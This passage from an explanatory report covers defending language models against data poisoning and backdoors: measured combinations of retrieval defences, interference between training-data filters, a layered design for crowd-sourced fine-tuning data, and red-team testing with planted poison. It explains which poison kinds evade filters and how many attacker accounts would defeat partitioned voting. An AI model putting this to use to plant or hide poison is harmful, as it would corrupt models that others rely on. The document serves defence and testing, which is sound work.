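Requiring two flags removes more poison and keeps more clean data than using one filter. Requiring all three keeps almost all the clean data but leaves in nearly half the poison. The choice between the second and third rows depends on whether leaving in eight more poisoned examples would do more harm than losing 1,436 more clean ones.

These gains depend on the filters being independent. If all three always agreed, every row would be the same as the first, and two of them would be useless.

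### Combinations measured in retrieval systems

Two studies directly measured combined defences in retrieval, where the poison is in documents that a language model looks up rather than in its training data. Their numbers therefore don't carry over to filtering a training set, but they show how defences can interact.

*SilentRetrieval* tested three defences. Hybrid search adds keyword matching to a search based on meaning. Reranking uses another model to score the results again. Isolation makes the language model answer from each of five passages separately and takes a vote. The last column shows what the attack success rate would be if each defence reduced it by the same proportion in combination as it did alone.

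| Defence | Attack success | Predicted by multiplying |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 57.5% | |
| Hybrid search | 52.3% | |
| Reranking | 46.8% | |
| Isolation | 38.2% | |
| Hybrid search and reranking | 41.5% | 42.6% |
| All three | 25.6% | 28.3% |

Together, the defences worked slightly better than expected from multiplying their separate effects. The attack still worked a quarter of the time, and each answer took six times as long. Using ten passages instead of five lowered the success rate to 21.3% but made answers take 11 times as long. When the attacker designed documents to get past hybrid search and reranking, success against that pair rose from 41.5% to 44.1%. The study didn't test an attacker who had adapted to all three defences.

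Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, found a case where adding a defence made things worse. Their first layer groups the retrieved passages by meaning and keeps the largest group. The second removes passages that begin by repeating the question. The third asks a language model whether each passage contradicts what it already believes. The table shows attack success on two sets of 100 questions:

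| Layers in use | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 67% | 87% |
| Grouping and repetition | 3% | 12% |
| All three | 9% | 31% |

The rise from 3% to 9% could be chance with so few questions, but chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 12% to 31%. Munir and colleagues attribute the increase to the language model discarding genuine passages that were worded differently from its own beliefs. Removing them would leave less true evidence to outweigh any remaining poison.

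The language-model check was useful against other attacks. When the attacker paraphrased the question instead of repeating it, the second layer removed almost nothing, but adding the check cut attack success on Natural Questions from 32% to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%.

When the poison was optimised for the search model, attacks succeeded about 74% of the time with no defence, about 71% with only the language-model check, and 57% with only grouping. Using both layers reduced the success rate to 27.8%, about half of what multiplying their separate effects would predict. This may be because the attacker planted five passages per question, and each layer alone removed too few to change the answer, while both together removed enough.

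### How defences for training data can interfere

Running filters one after another can weaken the later ones. The guarantee for spectral signatures, for example, requires clean and poisoned samples to be farther apart when poison is rarer. Suppose 10% of a class is poisoned and an earlier filter removes nine-tenths of the poison. The required distance rises from about 8 standard deviations to about 23, so the method may no longer find the rest. A defender can avoid this by running every filter on the original data and combining the results.

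Rewriting causes a similar problem if it comes first. It may remove an odd phrase that a filter would have used to find all the attacker's other samples, while leaving the harmful content in place. It also makes an output harder to trace to what a contributor wrote. The team should therefore filter before rewriting and keep the originals.

Some filters would also invalidate the guarantee that comes from splitting the data among many models and taking a vote. That guarantee assumes that one added sample affects only one model. But if a filter compares samples across the whole dataset, one added sample could change which others it removes, and so affect several models. Filtering each model's data separately preserves the guarantee, although the filter then can't find patterns that span the whole dataset.

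### A design for public contributions

Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a chatbot on 10,000 examples that volunteers submit through a website. It starts from a pretrained model that it trusts, and it is mainly worried about an attacker who needs about 90 poisoned examples, the most that Souly and colleagues needed for their GPT-3.5 backdoor. It could use these layers in this order:

| Layer | What it should catch | What it may miss |
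|---|---|---|
| 1. Record each account, hash each example and accept at most 20 per account | Bulk submissions and later tampering | An attacker with many accounts |
| 2. Assign each account to one of 20 parts | Nothing by itself, but it limits how far poison spreads | An attacker with accounts in most parts |
| 3. Run three filters on each part and remove examples with two flags | Repeated phrases, unusual answers, and harmful or false content | Ordinary-looking examples |
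| 4. Have people read 300 random examples | Common problems that no filter looks for | Rare or subtle poison |
| 5. Train one model on each part and let the models vote | Poison from a few accounts | Poison from many accounts |
| 6. Compare the result with the original model | Changed preferences that need no trigger | Behaviour with an unknown trigger |
| 7. Log and monitor use | Triggers that appear in real queries | Triggers that nobody has used yet |

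The cap and the vote support each other. To submit 90 examples, the attacker needs at least five accounts. The company assigns all of an account's examples to the same part of the data, so each account can affect only one of the 20 models. If 16 models prefer one answer and four prefer another, an attacker with five accounts can at most change the result to 11 against nine, and the original answer still wins. The guarantee therefore depends on how many accounts the attacker controls rather than how many examples they submit.

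The guarantee applies to a whole answer only if the answer is a single choice, such as which tool to use. For longer answers, the protection is much weaker. A company that can't afford to run 20 models for every answer could train one model with a penalty for moving too far from the original, but it would lose this guarantee.

An attacker with 50 accounts could probably reach most of the parts and defeat the vote. But 50 accounts using the same design would leave up to 1,000 similar examples, which should give the filters and human readers more to find. Littlewood and Strigini call this tailored diversity, in which each layer is strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

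The human audit is the weakest of the early layers. If 90 of the 10,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 300 has a 93% chance of including at least one. If readers recognise only 14% of the poison they see, their chance of finding any falls to about 31%. The audit is still worth doing because it could expose an attack that all the filters miss.

The company needs to decide separately how to handle examples with only one flag. At the rates used above, there would be about 1,440 of them, and about nine would be poisoned. Reading them all would take around 24 hours and might find one of the poisoned examples. The company could instead rewrite them with a model it trusts, which would at least remove many odd trigger strings.

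### Measuring what all the filters miss

The company can measure how its filters overlap by planting its own test poison. It should submit the examples through ordinary-looking accounts, because adding them straight to the dataset would bypass the first two layers. Someone other than the filters' developers should write the examples, and the company should do a test training run to confirm that each attack design works. It should also test one design at a time, since a filter may behave differently when several attacks are present.

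For every planted example, the company should record each filter's decision as well as the final outcome. Here are invented results for two of the filters, with 100 examples of each kind:

| Kind of test poison | Missed by A | Missed by B | Missed by both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Odd trigger string | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Trigger made of ordinary words | 20 | 30 | 12 |
| False claims about a product | 40 | 20 | 10 |
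| Harmless-looking examples of a bad habit | 90 | 92 | 86 |
| All 400 | 152 | 152 | 108 |

Each filter misses 38% of the poisoned examples overall, so if their misses were independent, both would miss about 14%. Both actually miss 27%, mostly because both fail on the last kind. An adaptive attacker would choose that kind, so the company should plan for a joint miss rate of 86%. If it required two flags before removing an example, it would also have to count the examples that only one filter caught as misses.

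Sometimes a company has only separate test results for each filter. Littlewood and Strigini give an upper limit for this case, based on the fact that two filters together can't miss more of any kind than the better one misses alone. If pᵢ is the share of attacks of kind i, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the two miss rates, then

joint miss rate ≤ Σ pᵢ × min(aᵢ, bᵢ)

For the table, the limit is (2 + 20 + 20 + 90)/400 = 33%. The true figure is 27%, but a slightly high limit is safer than the 14% estimate, which is far too low.

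Broad categories can still hide differences. When Littlewood and colleagues sorted their planted faults into two classes and used only the class averages, they estimated that two rounds of code reading would miss 20.7% of faults, compared with 24.4% when they used individual faults. The company should therefore keep separate results for each design within a category.

The test also needs many attack designs, because catching all 100 examples of one design is little evidence that the defences would catch others. To be 95% confident that fewer than one design in ten gets through, the company would have to test about 30 designs and see none succeed. Even then, the result applies only to attacks similar to those its testers thought of.

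The later layers also need testing. For each attack design, the company can train models on the data that passed the filters, then check whether the attack works and whether an auditor who doesn't know the design notices it. As in HALFLIFE, each layer's rate is then measured only on what got past the previous layer, so the company can multiply the rates without assuming the layers are independent. Training these models is affordable for a small fine-tuning set, but not for pretraining.

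Finally, the testers should see which examples got through and try again with better ones. The second round gives a more realistic estimate of how the system would perform against an attacker who has studied it. The company should then delete every test example and repeat the exercise whenever it changes a filter, a threshold or the order of the layers.
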